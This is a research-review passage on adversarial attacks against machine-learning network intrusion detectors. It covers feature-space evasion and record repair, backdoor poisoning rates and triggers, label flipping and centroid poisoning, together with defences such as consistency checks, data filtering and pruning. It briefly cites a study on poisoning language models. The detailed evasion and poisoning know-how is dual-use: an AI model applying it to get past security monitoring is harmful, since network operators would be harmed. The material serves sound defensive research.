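Zaro concludes that repair does not systematically weaken the attack. None of the differences at ε = 0.5 is statistically significant, and they don't all go in the same direction. But five random seeds are too few to rule out a moderate effect on detectors whose results vary as much as the convolutional network's. At the smaller budgets, the share of flows that this network missed fell from 9.1% to 5.7% with repair, a reduction of more than a third. Almost no flows evaded the trees even without repair, so their results provide little evidence about its effect.

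### Why both results can hold

The two studies repaired very different records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' attack could change all the features, including the columns that encode categories such as the protocol, so the repair had many changes to correct. Zaro's attacker could change only 42 of 82 features. Even without the repair, he rounded whole-number features, kept values within the range of the training data and put each minimum, mean and maximum in order, so his repair only had to restore the eight identities.

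The timing of the repair probably matters too. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' attack finished before the repair began, so it may have relied on changes that the repair then reversed. Zaro repaired the record after every step, so his attacks could adjust to the repairs. The score that guides SimBA, for example, was computed on a record that obeyed the identities.

The four-packet flow from earlier illustrates the difference. Suppose a detector calculates

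$$\text{score} = 4 - 0.5 \times \text{duration} - 0.004 \times \text{byte rate}$$

and raises an alert when the score is above zero. Besides one second of duration and 200 bytes per second, the budget allows a change of 1,000 bytes in the total.

| Record | Total bytes | Duration | Bytes per second | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 2 s | 500 | 1.0 | Yes |
| FGSM | 1,000 | 3 s | 700 | −0.3 | No |
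| FGSM, then repair | 1,000 | 3 s | 333 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Search among consistent records | 2,000 | 3 s | 667 | −0.2 | No |

FGSM raises the duration and the byte rate because both changes lower the detector's score. It leaves the total byte count unchanged because the detector doesn't use it. Repair then recalculates the rate as 1,000 bytes over three seconds, which makes the flow look more malicious than it did originally. A search that keeps the rate equal to total bytes divided by duration can add 1,000 bytes to the total, which allows both a longer duration and a higher rate. Sending every packet twice would add these bytes without changing the smallest, mean or largest packet size. An evaluator who repairs the flow only after the attack would count it as robust, although a consistent evasion exists within the same budget.

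Repairing records after the attack therefore tends to underestimate what an attacker could do with consistent records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues define the search among valid records mathematically but leave testing it to future work. In *CPAD*, Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) test something closer to this search. Their attack repeatedly changes the most influential features and moves the result back into the allowed space, and they report that it evades a deep learning detector on password guessing, botnet traffic and both kinds of denial of service. The attack in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* likewise recalculates any features that depend on one it has changed.

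Repair can also move a feature further than the budget allows. If the attack had halved the flow's duration to one second, the recalculated rate would have been 1,000 bytes per second, a change of 500 when the budget allows 200. An evaluator who doesn't check the distance again after repair may count evasions that exceed the budget. El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't report this distance for their repaired records, so even the best search among consistent records at ε = 0.1 might achieve less than their 58.8%.

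To separate these effects, an evaluator would need to compare three attacks on the same detector at the same budget: one without repair, one with repair at the end, and one that searches only consistent records. Neither study ran all three.

### What an impossible evasion can still tell an evaluator

Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, question whether such misclassifications reveal a weakness in the detector. They applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic and suggest that the perturbations may simply distort the classes. If an attack changes the record of a flood so much that it describes light traffic, "benign" may be the correct label. They recommend "extreme caution" when drawing conclusions about robustness and defences from feature-space attacks.

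Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) apply the argument to adversarial training in *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*. They ask whether training on FGSM records is a suitable way to prepare a detector for attacks that change packets. Using traffic from their own testbed, they compared an attack on the features with one on the traffic itself, and they call for more basic research on protection against attacks on traffic. One reason for doubt is that a detector trained on inconsistent records could learn to recognise the inconsistencies. It would then do very well against further FGSM records but gain nothing against real packets, which don't contain those inconsistencies.

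The same three researchers returned to the problem in *Similarity Is Not Enough* (2026). Espindola and colleagues cite it as evidence that an altered record can fool a detector even though its features contradict one another. As the title suggests, staying close to the original record is not enough to show that the altered traffic could exist.

Feature-space tests are still useful despite this critique, because a low success rate can be more informative than a high one. Zaro's exact search on tree ensembles allowed many inconsistent records as well as the consistent ones, and still at most about 1% of the tested flows could evade detection. Also requiring records to satisfy the eight identities could only lower that share, as long as the recalculated features stay within the budget. This reasoning applies only to an exact search or a certificate, since an ordinary attack may have missed evasions.

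A high feature-space success rate also directly indicates a risk if the attacker can reach the flow records. Espindola and colleagues treat access to the feature pipeline as a separate route of attack. An intruder who has taken over the machine that computes or stores the records could edit them without sending any altered packets. An operator could catch careless edits by running consistency checks before the detector. At ε = 0.1, the eight checks would have caught more than 98% of the successful evasions that changed volume features, though an intruder who knew the checks could make edits that pass them.

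### Perturbations that fade when saved as packets

Converting an altered record into packets can undo the attack, even when the attack method is designed for that conversion. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* studied PANDA, a framework that turns 235 packets into a greyscale image. Each row is one packet, and each column is one bit of its timing, addresses, ports or length. A program can decode an unaltered image back into packets. PANDA uses FGSM to change only the 32 columns that hold the time since the previous packet.

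The altered images fooled the autoencoder that PANDA attacks. But when the researchers saved the images as packet captures and read them back in, the scores returned to nearly what they were for the original malicious traffic. They say this happened because a capture has to round times to whole microseconds and its timestamps must move forward.

The researchers used a perturbation size of ε = 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1 because evasion worked best there. When FGSM changes a timing bit by this amount, the bit becomes 0.5, but a bit in a packet must be 0 or 1. The perturbed image values therefore had to change again before anyone could send the traffic.

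### Detecting the perturbation itself

The same researchers built two detectors of altered traffic, intended to run alongside the main one. The first uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and the network's output. It raises an alert when the timing columns account for at least 16% of the total error. The second is a small autoencoder trained on the timing bits alone.

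| Detector | Input | Unaltered windows flagged | Altered windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of error in the timing columns | Altered images in memory | 2 of 39,058 | 38,947 of 39,058 |
| Autoencoder on timing bits | Saved packet captures | 1 of 1,342 | 1,323 of 1,342 |

The rates of 99.7% and 98.6% are high, but neither test matches the case an operator would face. The first used images that had not yet been converted to packets, so they could contain the half-bits that real traffic can't. The second used saved captures, but saving had already removed most of the perturbation's effect on the main detector, so many of these flows would probably have raised an alert anyway. The useful test would be on traffic that survives the conversion and still evades the main detector.

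Performance also varied by device and attack. For camera traffic, the timing columns accounted for about 4% of the error before the attack and 32% after it, well below and well above the threshold. For ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another machine on a local network, their share rose only from 12% to 19%. On one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service detection, a related kind of probing.

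These results all use ε = 0.5. A weaker perturbation might put less of the error into the timing columns, and the researchers don't report how detection changes with ε. They also assume the attacker doesn't know about the extra detectors. Since both detectors use only timing, an attacker who altered ports or packet lengths instead might avoid them. An attacker who knew about them could search for a change that fools all the detectors at once.

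### Choosing features that attackers cannot easily change

A defender can also restrict the attacker by choosing which features the detector measures. The Perturb-ability Score, from a 2024 paper by elShehaby and Matrawy, rates each feature from 0 (extremely hard to change through real traffic) to 1 (easy to change). The score is the geometric mean of five components, so a zero in any component makes the score zero.

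One component is zero for features that identify the protocol, an address or a port, or that describe the state of the connection, because changing these would break the connection or misdirect the attack. Another depends on how many values a feature can take. It gives 0.5 to a feature with two values, such as a flag, and rises to 1 for features with 255 or more. A third component accounts for correlated features:

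$$PS_3 = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{2^{k}}$$

Here k is the number of other features that correlate with this one. The component is 1 when k is 0 and about 0.56 when k is 3. The reasoning is that following a gradient may mean raising one feature and lowering another when in real traffic they can only change together.

The last two components are at least 0.5 for any feature that varies, so they affect the total only slightly. A flag that scores 0.5 because it has only two values, and 1 on everything else, has a total of 0.87. elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately kept this effect small because some attackers change their traffic without using gradients, and correlations hinder those attackers less.

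The defender can then remove the high-scoring features before training, or replace them with neutral values to preserve the model's structure. elShehaby and Matrawy report that, across several models and three public datasets, both methods left the models much less vulnerable to evasion and still good at detecting attacks. The defence doesn't depend on which norm or attack method the attacker uses.

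How well this defence works depends on what the attacker controls. Features of the server's replies, for example, offer little protection if she runs the server. She can usually choose her own source port, but changing the destination port can stop the attack from reaching its target.

Removing easily changed features, such as packet timing and sizes, also discards information that often distinguishes a flood or a password-guessing attempt from ordinary use. Some features that are harder to change may identify the test network instead of the attack, such as the TCP flags and window sizes that *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* leaves out. A detector built mainly on such features could withstand large perturbations in the laboratory and still perform poorly on another network, so an evaluator should also test it there.

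## How much training data must be poisoned to plant a backdoor?

Published figures range from 0.001% to 10% of training samples, and even poisoning 10% got only 63% of attacks past one detector. The amount needed depends on whether the attacker can set labels, how large the trigger is and how the detector represents traffic. Some of the smallest figures may be misleading, because a trigger can sometimes fool an unpoisoned detector.

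### How a detector learns a trigger

If the attacker can set labels, she adds the trigger to malicious flows and labels them benign. The flows' other features still look malicious, so the easiest way for the detector to fit the false labels is to associate the trigger with the benign label. In a clean-label attack, she can't set labels and adds the trigger only to traffic that really is benign. In both cases, she later adds the same trigger to an attack so that the detector will classify it as benign. The detector classifies traffic without the trigger almost as well as before, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

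Clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned samples because correctly labelled records have less effect on the trigger's weight. Suppose a logistic regression's weighted sum is 5 for a typical malicious flow and −5 for a typical benign one, which gives scores of 0.993 and 0.007. During training, each record that carries the trigger changes the trigger's weight in proportion to the gap between the record's score and its label, which is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The gap is 0.993 for a malicious flow falsely labelled benign and 0.007 for a correctly labelled benign flow, so the falsely labelled flow has about 150 times as much effect at the start of training.

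A clean-label attacker can widen that gap by choosing a trigger that makes benign traffic look more suspicious. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) create such a trigger by setting the features that matter most to the classification to values from the high end of malicious traffic. They reach those values by adding real connections to benign traffic, because an attacker can add connections but can't remove other people's.

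### Two kinds of dose

A backdoor's strength depends on the poisoning rate and the size of the trigger. When the trigger consists of extra traffic, researchers can also measure its size by the number of packets or connections the attacker must add.

A high poisoning rate doesn't necessarily make up for a small trigger. *RPP* (2026), which presents a general method for detecting poisoned samples, kept the rate constant and made the triggers smaller. It was then hard for any of the attacks it tested to maintain a high attack success rate.

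In a training set of a million samples, a poisoning rate of 1% means 10,000 poisoned samples, 0.1% means 1,000 and 0.001% means 10. A sample may be a flow, a packet or a summary of many connections, so the same rate can require very different amounts of traffic.

### Clean-label attacks at 0.1% to 10%

Severi and colleagues ran their main tests on CTU-13, a recording of botnet traffic on a university network. Each sample summarises 30 seconds of connections between one internal machine and one port. The researchers built triggers from eight features, trained detectors on the poisoned data and then added the triggers to 200 malicious test samples.

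The attack success rate against gradient boosting was as high as 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and reached 95% at 1%. The F1 score on clean data changed by less than 0.037 on average. Triggers made from eight randomly chosen features did worse overall and gave inconsistent results.

The same kind of attack was much weaker when an autoencoder supplied the features. The autoencoder compressed blocks of 100 connections, and a neural network classified the result. The trigger took up 50 connections, because smaller triggers worked poorly. The table gives averages over five runs.

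| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples per million | ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1.3% | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 10,000 | 6.6% | 4.5 points |
| 2% | 20,000 | 16.6% | 13.4 points |
| 4% | 40,000 | 36.2% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 50,000 | 40.6% | 14.0 points |
| 10% | 100,000 | 63.4% | 10.9 points |

The researchers had expected a weaker attack because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct traffic without using the labels. It may discard some of the trigger before it reaches the classifier. The comparison with gradient boosting also involves a different classifier and a different way of grouping connections. A neural network without the autoencoder was already harder to attack than gradient boosting, with an ASR of about 70% for the full trigger.

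Triggers with more connections generally worked better. When the researchers removed every connection that wasn't needed to produce the chosen feature values, the ASR against the neural network fell from about 70% to 40%. They also generated triggers with a statistical model of which values occur together in ordinary traffic. These had even fewer connections, yet their ASR against the neural network was over 70%, which suggests that a trigger's strength depends on more than its number of connections.

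Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, planted clean-label triggers by inserting bursts of extra packets into the benign traffic of a single device. The bursts changed the averages and other statistics that the detector uses as features. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the ASR was 97% for a ping flood but varied widely between attacks.

| Attack carrying the trigger | ASR at 2% |
|---|---|
| Flood of industrial control messages | 98% |
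| Flood of ping messages | 97% |
| Flood of connection requests | 82% |
| Interception of industrial control traffic | 78% |
| ARP spoofing | 98% |
| Wiretapping | 95% |
| Fuzzing | 92% |
| Mirai botnet | 39% |

Chathoth and Lee suggest that Mirai did worse because its dataset is small and each device contributed few packets. The attack success rate rose when they used more trigger packets or shortened the delay between them, to as little as a tenth. Raising the poisoning rate had little effect until it passed a threshold.

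The 2% figure is the share of the training data that comes from a poisoned recording. Only a fifth of the original packets in that recording were selected for trigger injection, so the attacker's packets may make up less than 2% of the data.

### Can ten flows in a million be enough?

Spelter and colleagues report effective backdoors at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, a hundredth of the lowest rate in the CTU-13 tests. They used a neural network with five hidden layers and planted triggers in single features of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On average across four attack types, timing features such as the total time between packets needed the least poisoning. Features that measure packets per second needed much more.

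The paper reports weaker results for password guessing, with an ASR of 28% at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. The researchers don't give the size of the training set, but these poisoning rates correspond to 10, 20 and 50 flows per million. Poisoning 0.001% of the data had some effect but didn't make the backdoor reliable.

Triggers with two features did better on average than those with one. A trigger combining flow duration with the total time between forward packets reached 80% attack success for password guessing at a poisoning rate of 0.002%, and 100% for botnet traffic and distributed denial of service at 0.005%. The poisoning rate counts all modified flows across both features, so the improvement doesn't come from poisoning twice as many flows.

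In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) poisoned a much larger share of the training data, 1%, and gave the poisoned samples false labels. Their trigger was an unusual time-to-live (TTL), a number in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. The highest TTL in a flow ranged from 62 to 64 in their data, and the trigger set it to 66. On a scale where 62 is 0 and 64 is 1, the trigger value would be 2, so this is a large perturbation even though it affects only one feature.

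The poisoned detector caught 91% of malicious flows without the trigger and 5% with it. When the trigger also set the lowest TTL to 61, the detector caught none. The published detection rates are all consistent with a test sample of 231 malicious flows, in which the difference between 5% and zero is 12 flows. The researchers tested no poisoning rate below 1%, so their experiment doesn't show how little poisoning this trigger needs.

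### Would the trigger have worked anyway?

A backdoor attack can have a high success rate because the poisoning changed how the detector responds to the trigger, or because the trigger alters malicious traffic so much that an unpoisoned detector would miss it too. The second case is an evasion attack, which doesn't need poisoning.

To separate the two causes, an evaluator can add the same trigger to the same malicious flows and test them on a clean detector. Suppose both detectors catch all of 1,000 malicious flows before the trigger is added:

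| | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed without the trigger | 0 | 0 |
| Missed with the trigger | 700 | 950 |

The usual calculation gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 95%, but poisoning raised it by only 25 percentage points. Training several clean detectors with different seeds would show how much of that increase could be due to chance.

Severi and colleagues' 2023 study counts only samples that a clean detector classified correctly before the trigger was added. This excludes attacks the detector would have missed anyway, but it doesn't measure the effect of the trigger itself. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the generated trigger can make the neural network misclassify traffic even without poisoning. The attack success rate of over 70% for that trigger and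 network is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor.

Chathoth and Lee don't report a clean-detector test either, and they calculate the ASR over all samples with triggers, including any that the detector would have missed without one. Adding packets to an attack changes its traffic statistics, so adding more of them could raise the ASR even if the training data were clean. They found that more trigger packets work better, but this could be due to the backdoor or to the changed statistics.

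Spelter and colleagues note that clean detectors are often highly sensitive to changes in particular features. When they searched for a trigger they had planted in the backward packets per second feature, 20 other features needed smaller changes to get at least 80% of malicious flows classified as benign.

They therefore compared the suspect detector with a baseline that learned to imitate its benign behaviour from a small set of trusted data. For each feature, they found the highest attack success rate that any tested change achieved on each detector. The two rates differed by only 16 percentage points when they poisoned flow duration, and by 10 points when they poisoned the total time between backward packets. If the poisoned detectors' rates were close to 100%, the baselines' rates must have been about 84% and 90%.

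These figures aren't a direct control, because the highest rate on the baseline may come from a change other than the planted trigger. The search could also stop as soon as it reached its target ASR, which might hide a larger difference. But the figures leave open the possibility that timing triggers needed so little poisoning because many of them already worked on clean detectors.

The password-guessing results are better evidence of a real backdoor. If the trigger was the same at every poisoning rate, its effect on a clean detector can't explain why the ASR rose from 28% to 100%. A clean detector would probably miss no more than about 28% of these flows, unless results vary greatly between training runs.

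A trigger that combined forward packets per second with total packets per second had an average attack success rate close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning rates tested. The two features may reinforce each other, as the researchers suggest, but the results would look the same if the trigger also fooled a model trained on clean data. Testing the trigger at a poisoning rate of zero would distinguish these explanations.

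### Does the rate or the number of samples matter?

The intrusion-detection studies raise the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned samples together, so they can't show which one determines success. If it is the number, an attacker would need to poison a smaller share of a larger training set. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant regardless of dataset size.

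The amount of poisoned data needed to backdoor an intrusion detector may depend on whether the trigger also occurs in ordinary data. Suppose a million training flows include ten poisoned flows labelled benign and two correctly labelled malicious flows that happen to contain the trigger. The poisoned flows outnumber the conflicting ones by five to one. If the operator adds nine million flows of the same kind without further poisoning, there will be 20 conflicting flows and still only ten poisoned ones. The attacker would then need 100 poisoned flows, the same share of the training data as before, to restore the five-to-one ratio.

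If the trigger value never occurs naturally, as with a TTL of 66 in Høyheim and colleagues' data, none of the extra flows conflict with it. Ten poisoned flows might still be enough, although they would have less influence on each round of training. Tree ensembles can add another limit because many training programs set a minimum number of records per leaf. If that minimum is 20, a tree can't create a separate leaf for ten poisoned flows, whatever their share of the data.

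A poisoning rate calculated over the whole dataset can also hide heavy poisoning of one class. Only about 60,000 of Høyheim and colleagues' 1.9 million flows are malicious. They describe the poisoned 1% as equally distributed among malicious and benign traffic. If this means half from each class, the attacker relabelled about 9,600 malicious flows, or 16% of the malicious class. If it means 1% of each class, the attacker relabelled only about 600.

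An experiment could separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned flows by adding clean flows to a fixed set of poisoned ones, then repeating the test with the rate held constant. It should start at low rates, where success can change quickly. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tests models that describe program code. The ASR was zero at 0.01% and over 80% at 0.1% in most experiments, so testing only rates of 1% and above would have missed the rise.

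### When many organisations train one detector

In federated training, several organisations train copies of a detector on their own traffic and send the changes to a server, which combines them into a shared model without seeing the traffic. The share of participants who are malicious is then another measure of attack strength, alongside the poisoning rate in each participant's data and the size of the trigger.

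Suppose 20 organisations have 50,000 flows each. One malicious participant who poisons 10% of her data contributes 5,000 poisoned flows, the same number as ten who each poison 1%. The overall poisoning rate is 0.5% in both cases, but the attacks may not be equally successful. With a single attacker, 19 of the 20 updates come from data without the trigger, and a simple average gives her update a weight of one twentieth.

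A malicious participant can counter the effect of averaging by scaling up her update. If she multiplies it by 20 and the server accepts it, averaging no longer reduces its effect. The overall poisoning rate is therefore a poor measure of attack strength unless the evaluator also reports how many participants are malicious and whether the server limits update size.

Spelter and colleagues cite defences that look for anomalous updates. It is difficult to set a limit on how unusual an update can be, because an honest organisation with unusual traffic may also exceed it. Some defences against ordinary backdoors are also difficult to use in a federated setting. Høyheim and colleagues' method needs data that contains the trigger, which they acknowledge a defender in that setting may not have.

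None of these backdoor experiments used federated training. The closest is Chathoth and Lee's, where the attacker controlled one of several devices but the operator trained on all the devices' traffic together. The backdoor worked on attacks from other devices, and poisoning traffic from more devices made it more successful. This suggests that the number of sources an attacker controls can matter, but it is weak evidence of how well a backdoor would survive when federated training averages the devices' updates.

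### How much success remains after cleaning the data?

Severi and colleagues (2024) tried to remove poisoned samples before training the final detector. Their method groups benign-labelled samples with similar values in the most important features. It treats the largest group as clean, trains a temporary detector on that group and the malicious samples, and measures the detector's error on the other groups. It then adds the groups with the lowest error and repeats the process until it has accepted 80% of the groups.

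The defender can discard the remaining groups (filtering) or keep them but replace their most important features with values from accepted samples (patching). The table gives results for gradient boosting on CTU-13, averaged over five seeds and two ways of choosing the trigger's features.

| Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, filtering | F1, filtering | ASR, patching | F1, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
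| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 94.8% | 11.0% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 9.3% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 95.3% |

Filtering usually removed more of the backdoor, but at some rates it also reduced performance on clean data more. In the 2023 study, gradient boosting had an F1 score of 95.9% when trained on clean data, but the score was as low as 85.9% after filtering because the discarded groups also contained legitimate samples.

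The filtered detectors also approximate the missing control. They were trained on data with most of the poison removed, and the trigger had almost no effect on them. This suggests that poisoning, not the trigger alone, caused most of the original success against gradient boosting.

The method was less reliable on malware files. Filtering left an ASR of 6% to 21%, but patching at a poisoning rate of 2% left it at 68%, higher than the 59% without a defence. An attacker could also adapt by including less important features in her trigger. This would make poisoned samples harder to group together, though the researchers expect it to make the attack less successful too. That loss might be smaller if the poisoned samples have false labels, since Høyheim and colleagues' trigger worked even though TTL is normally a poor indicator of whether traffic is malicious.

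Another defence, Selective Amnesia, makes a neural network forget what it has learned by training it on wrong labels, then retrains it on trusted data. Severi and colleagues (2024) found that trusted data equal to 1% of the training set was too little to stop the attack. With 5%, the ASR fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't remove the backdoor completely. For a training set of a million samples, 5% means the defender must check 50,000, whereas the attacker may have poisoned only a few thousand.

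### Removing a backdoor from a trained detector

Spelter and colleagues prune the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, then train the network a little further on clean data. The table gives their results for password guessing.

| Poisoning rate | Flows per million | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
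| 0.010% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

The exception is 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the backdoor always worked. The researchers don't explain why pruning did worse there. The table gives one result per rate, so this may be due to chance in training or pruning. The low ASR at the other rates suggests that this trigger has little effect on a clean detector, though pruning may have made the network less sensitive to the feature than a clean detector is.

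Høyheim and colleagues removed individual connections between neurons without retraining the network. They first calculated how much each feature contributed to every benign prediction and grouped predictions with similar contributions. In the test with one trigger feature, one group contained 3,233 flows, all with a TTL of 66. They then removed the connections from the TTL feature that the network typically used for this group.

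Detection of malicious flows rose from 5% to 91% with the single-feature trigger present, and from zero to 90% with the two-feature trigger. Performance without the trigger hardly changed. The two-feature trigger was somewhat harder to isolate. The grouping left 430 of the 3,573 flows containing it among ordinary traffic, compared with 3 of 3,236 for the single-feature trigger.

The method can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong but legitimate correlation, so an analyst has to decide whether a suspicious feature should matter. Chathoth and Lee tried to detect their packet triggers with a related method that groups the activity of the network's last hidden layer, but it failed because attacks with the trigger were spread across the same groups as benign traffic. Høyheim and colleagues' trigger was a fixed value outside the normal range, whereas Chathoth and Lee's burst of packets changes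 many statistics by amounts that depend on the surrounding traffic. That may make the burst harder to isolate, but the two studies also used different data and detectors, and neither tested its defence on the other's trigger.

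## How much poisoned data weakens a detector without a trigger?

Poisoning about 1% of the training data badly weakened one anomaly detector, but the same model with a different setting barely changed until the share passed 30%. Without a trigger, poisoned samples usually have to counteract correct samples of similar traffic, so the amount needed depends on how many correct samples there are and how much each poisoned sample affects the detector. The attacker can mislabel training data, which moves a classifier's boundary, or send traffic that changes what an anomaly detector learns as normal.

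### What wrong labels do to a classifier

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a record is malicious and raises an alert when p is above 0.5. The attacker relabels a random share f of the malicious training records as benign. A record that had a malicious label with probability p now has one with probability (1 − f)p. If the classifier learns these new probabilities accurately, it misses every record for which

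$$(1-f)\,p \le 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{0.5}{1-f}$$

When the attacker relabels 20% of the malicious records (f = 20%), the classifier misses records whose original probability was 0.625 or less. With f = 40%, that limit rises to 0.83. Many attacks have a probability close to 1, so they still trigger alerts until the attacker has relabelled nearly half the malicious records, and at 50% the classifier misses every attack.

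Even then, the operator may be able to repair the damage by lowering the decision threshold. Random relabelling multiplies every probability by the same factor, so malicious records still score higher than benign ones. With f = 60%, a malicious record's score falls from 0.99 to about 0.40 and a benign record's from 0.01 to 0.004, so a threshold of 0.1 still separates them.

Random label errors in both directions do even less harm. If the attacker flips a random share f of all labels, the probability p that an input is labeled malicious becomes f + (1 − 2f)p. For any f below 50%, this is above 0.5 exactly when p was, so the decision boundary doesn't move.

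Real classifiers do worse because they learn from limited data. Suppose a decision tree has leaves with five training records each, all of the same class, and the attacker flips 20% of labels at random. In about 6% of the leaves, at least three labels will be wrong, so the tree will predict the wrong class there. Larger leaves are less likely to end up with a majority of wrong labels.

In *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023) test random label flips at this 20% rate. They attack logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector classifier, XGBoost and an eight-layer neural network, using data from KDD Cup '99, an old intrusion-detection dataset. They also test an attack that uses distance to choose which labels to flip, which they consider more challenging because it targets the samples with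 the most influence on the classifier.

The distance attack uses a distance threshold of 0.5, which isn't a poisoning rate. A fair comparison with random flipping would require changing the same number of labels in both attacks. The test labels must also stay correct, because a perfect detector would appear 80% accurate if 20% of them were wrong.

An attacker who can choose which labels to change may need to change far fewer labels. Suppose a million training flows include 100,000 malicious ones, of which 2,000 are port scans. Relabelling 60% of all malicious flows as benign changes 60,000 labels, or 6% of the dataset, while relabelling 60% of the port scans changes only 1,200, or 0.12%. If the classifier can tell port scans from other traffic, it will learn to classify them as benign.

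### How many points does it take to move a mean?

A simple anomaly detector calculates the mean of n normal training points and flags any new point farther than a radius r from that mean. The detector then learns from the points it accepts. An attacker wants to move the mean by a distance D, so that an intrusion now outside the radius falls inside it.

Her best move is to place each point on the line from the mean to the intrusion, exactly r from the current mean. A point further away would be more effective, but the detector would reject it. If the detector keeps every training point, the first poisoned point moves the mean by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points, the total distance is

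$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{r}{n+k} \;\le\; r\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad i \ge n\left(e^{D/r}-1\right)$$

The number of points grows exponentially with the distance because each new point has less weight than the last.

If each new point replaces a random old one, the training set stays the same size. On average, the removed point lies at the current mean, so each poisoned point moves the mean by r/n. The attacker then needs about nD/r points. The table compares the two rules for n = 1,000.

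| Distance to move | Every point kept | Random point replaced | Poisoned share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | 105 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5r | 649 | 500 | 39% |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 | 86% |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 | 95% |

The final poisoned share is the same under both rules. After 3,000 random replacements, only about 50 of the original 1,000 points remain, while a detector that keeps everything has 1,000 original points among about 20,000. Replacement reduces the number of poisoned points the attacker needs because it discards original points that she would otherwise have to outweigh. For small distances, however, she needs almost the same number under both rules.

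Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph published the exponential result in 2006. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, also gives a version for a detector that retrains only T times during the attack:

$$i \ge n\left[\left(1-\frac{D}{rT}\right)^{-T}-1\right]$$

The mean doesn't move between retrainings, so the attacker can't place points any further out until the next one. Moving the mean by 3r takes about 21,000 points with 52 retrainings, 34,000 with ten and 255,000 with four. Three or fewer retrainings can't move it that far, because each one moves it by less than r.

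These results assume that the attacker knows the training data and the detector's current state, supplies all new traffic, and can give that traffic any features she wants. A weaker attacker would need more points. The results also assume that the detector doesn't learn from points it flags. If it did, a single point about 3,000 radii away could move the mean by 3r, provided the features allowed such an extreme value.

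Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the linear result for detectors that replace old data. They also tested replacing the old point nearest to the new one. Although this rule preserves the variety of the training set, in simulations with 100 training points the mean still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points. It moved faster in data with more dimensions, because points lie further apart there and each replacement can shift the mean more.

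Kloft and Laskov then attacked this nearest-point version with real web requests, represented by the three-byte sequences each request contained. The detector started with 250 normal requests and a radius that gave a 0.1% false-positive rate. Getting each of 20 different exploits accepted took between zero and about 88 poisoned requests, at most 35% of the original number. The mean moved about half as fast as the linear formula predicts for random replacement. They attribute the slower movement to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into real requests.

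### When other people's traffic pulls the mean back

An attacker on a real network usually controls only part of the new traffic. Suppose each new point is hers with probability ν. Her points push the mean towards the intrusion by r/n each, while normal points pull it back by an average of D/n. The mean stops moving when these effects balance:

$$\nu r = (1-\nu)D \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r$$

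| Attacker's share of new traffic | Furthest the mean can move, on average |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05r |
| 15% | 0.18r |
| 20% | 0.25r |
| 50% | r |
| 75% | 3r |

This limit is stronger than the exponential one. An attacker who controls half the traffic can't expect to move the mean by 3r, however long she continues.

Kloft and Laskov calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to control for each of their 20 exploits, this time with 1,000 training requests. The exploits lay only 0.058r to 0.179r beyond the detector's radius, so the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. To check the highest figure, they simulated the attack for that exploit. It failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, close to the predicted 15.2%.

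The exploits were so close to the radius r that keeping every training point would hardly have helped the detector. For a distance of 0.179r and 1,000 training points, an attacker who controlled all new traffic would need at least 196 points if the detector kept everything and 179 if it replaced old points. If the attacker controlled 16% of new traffic, the formula for the mean's gradual movement gives about 3,300 new requests, about 535 of them the attacker's, before the mean has shifted far enough.

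Kloft and Laskov argue that producing 5% to 20% of the traffic on a busy website could be too expensive. It might be easy on a small website, where an attacker could reach a 15.2% share by sending about 180 requests a day if other people send 1,000.

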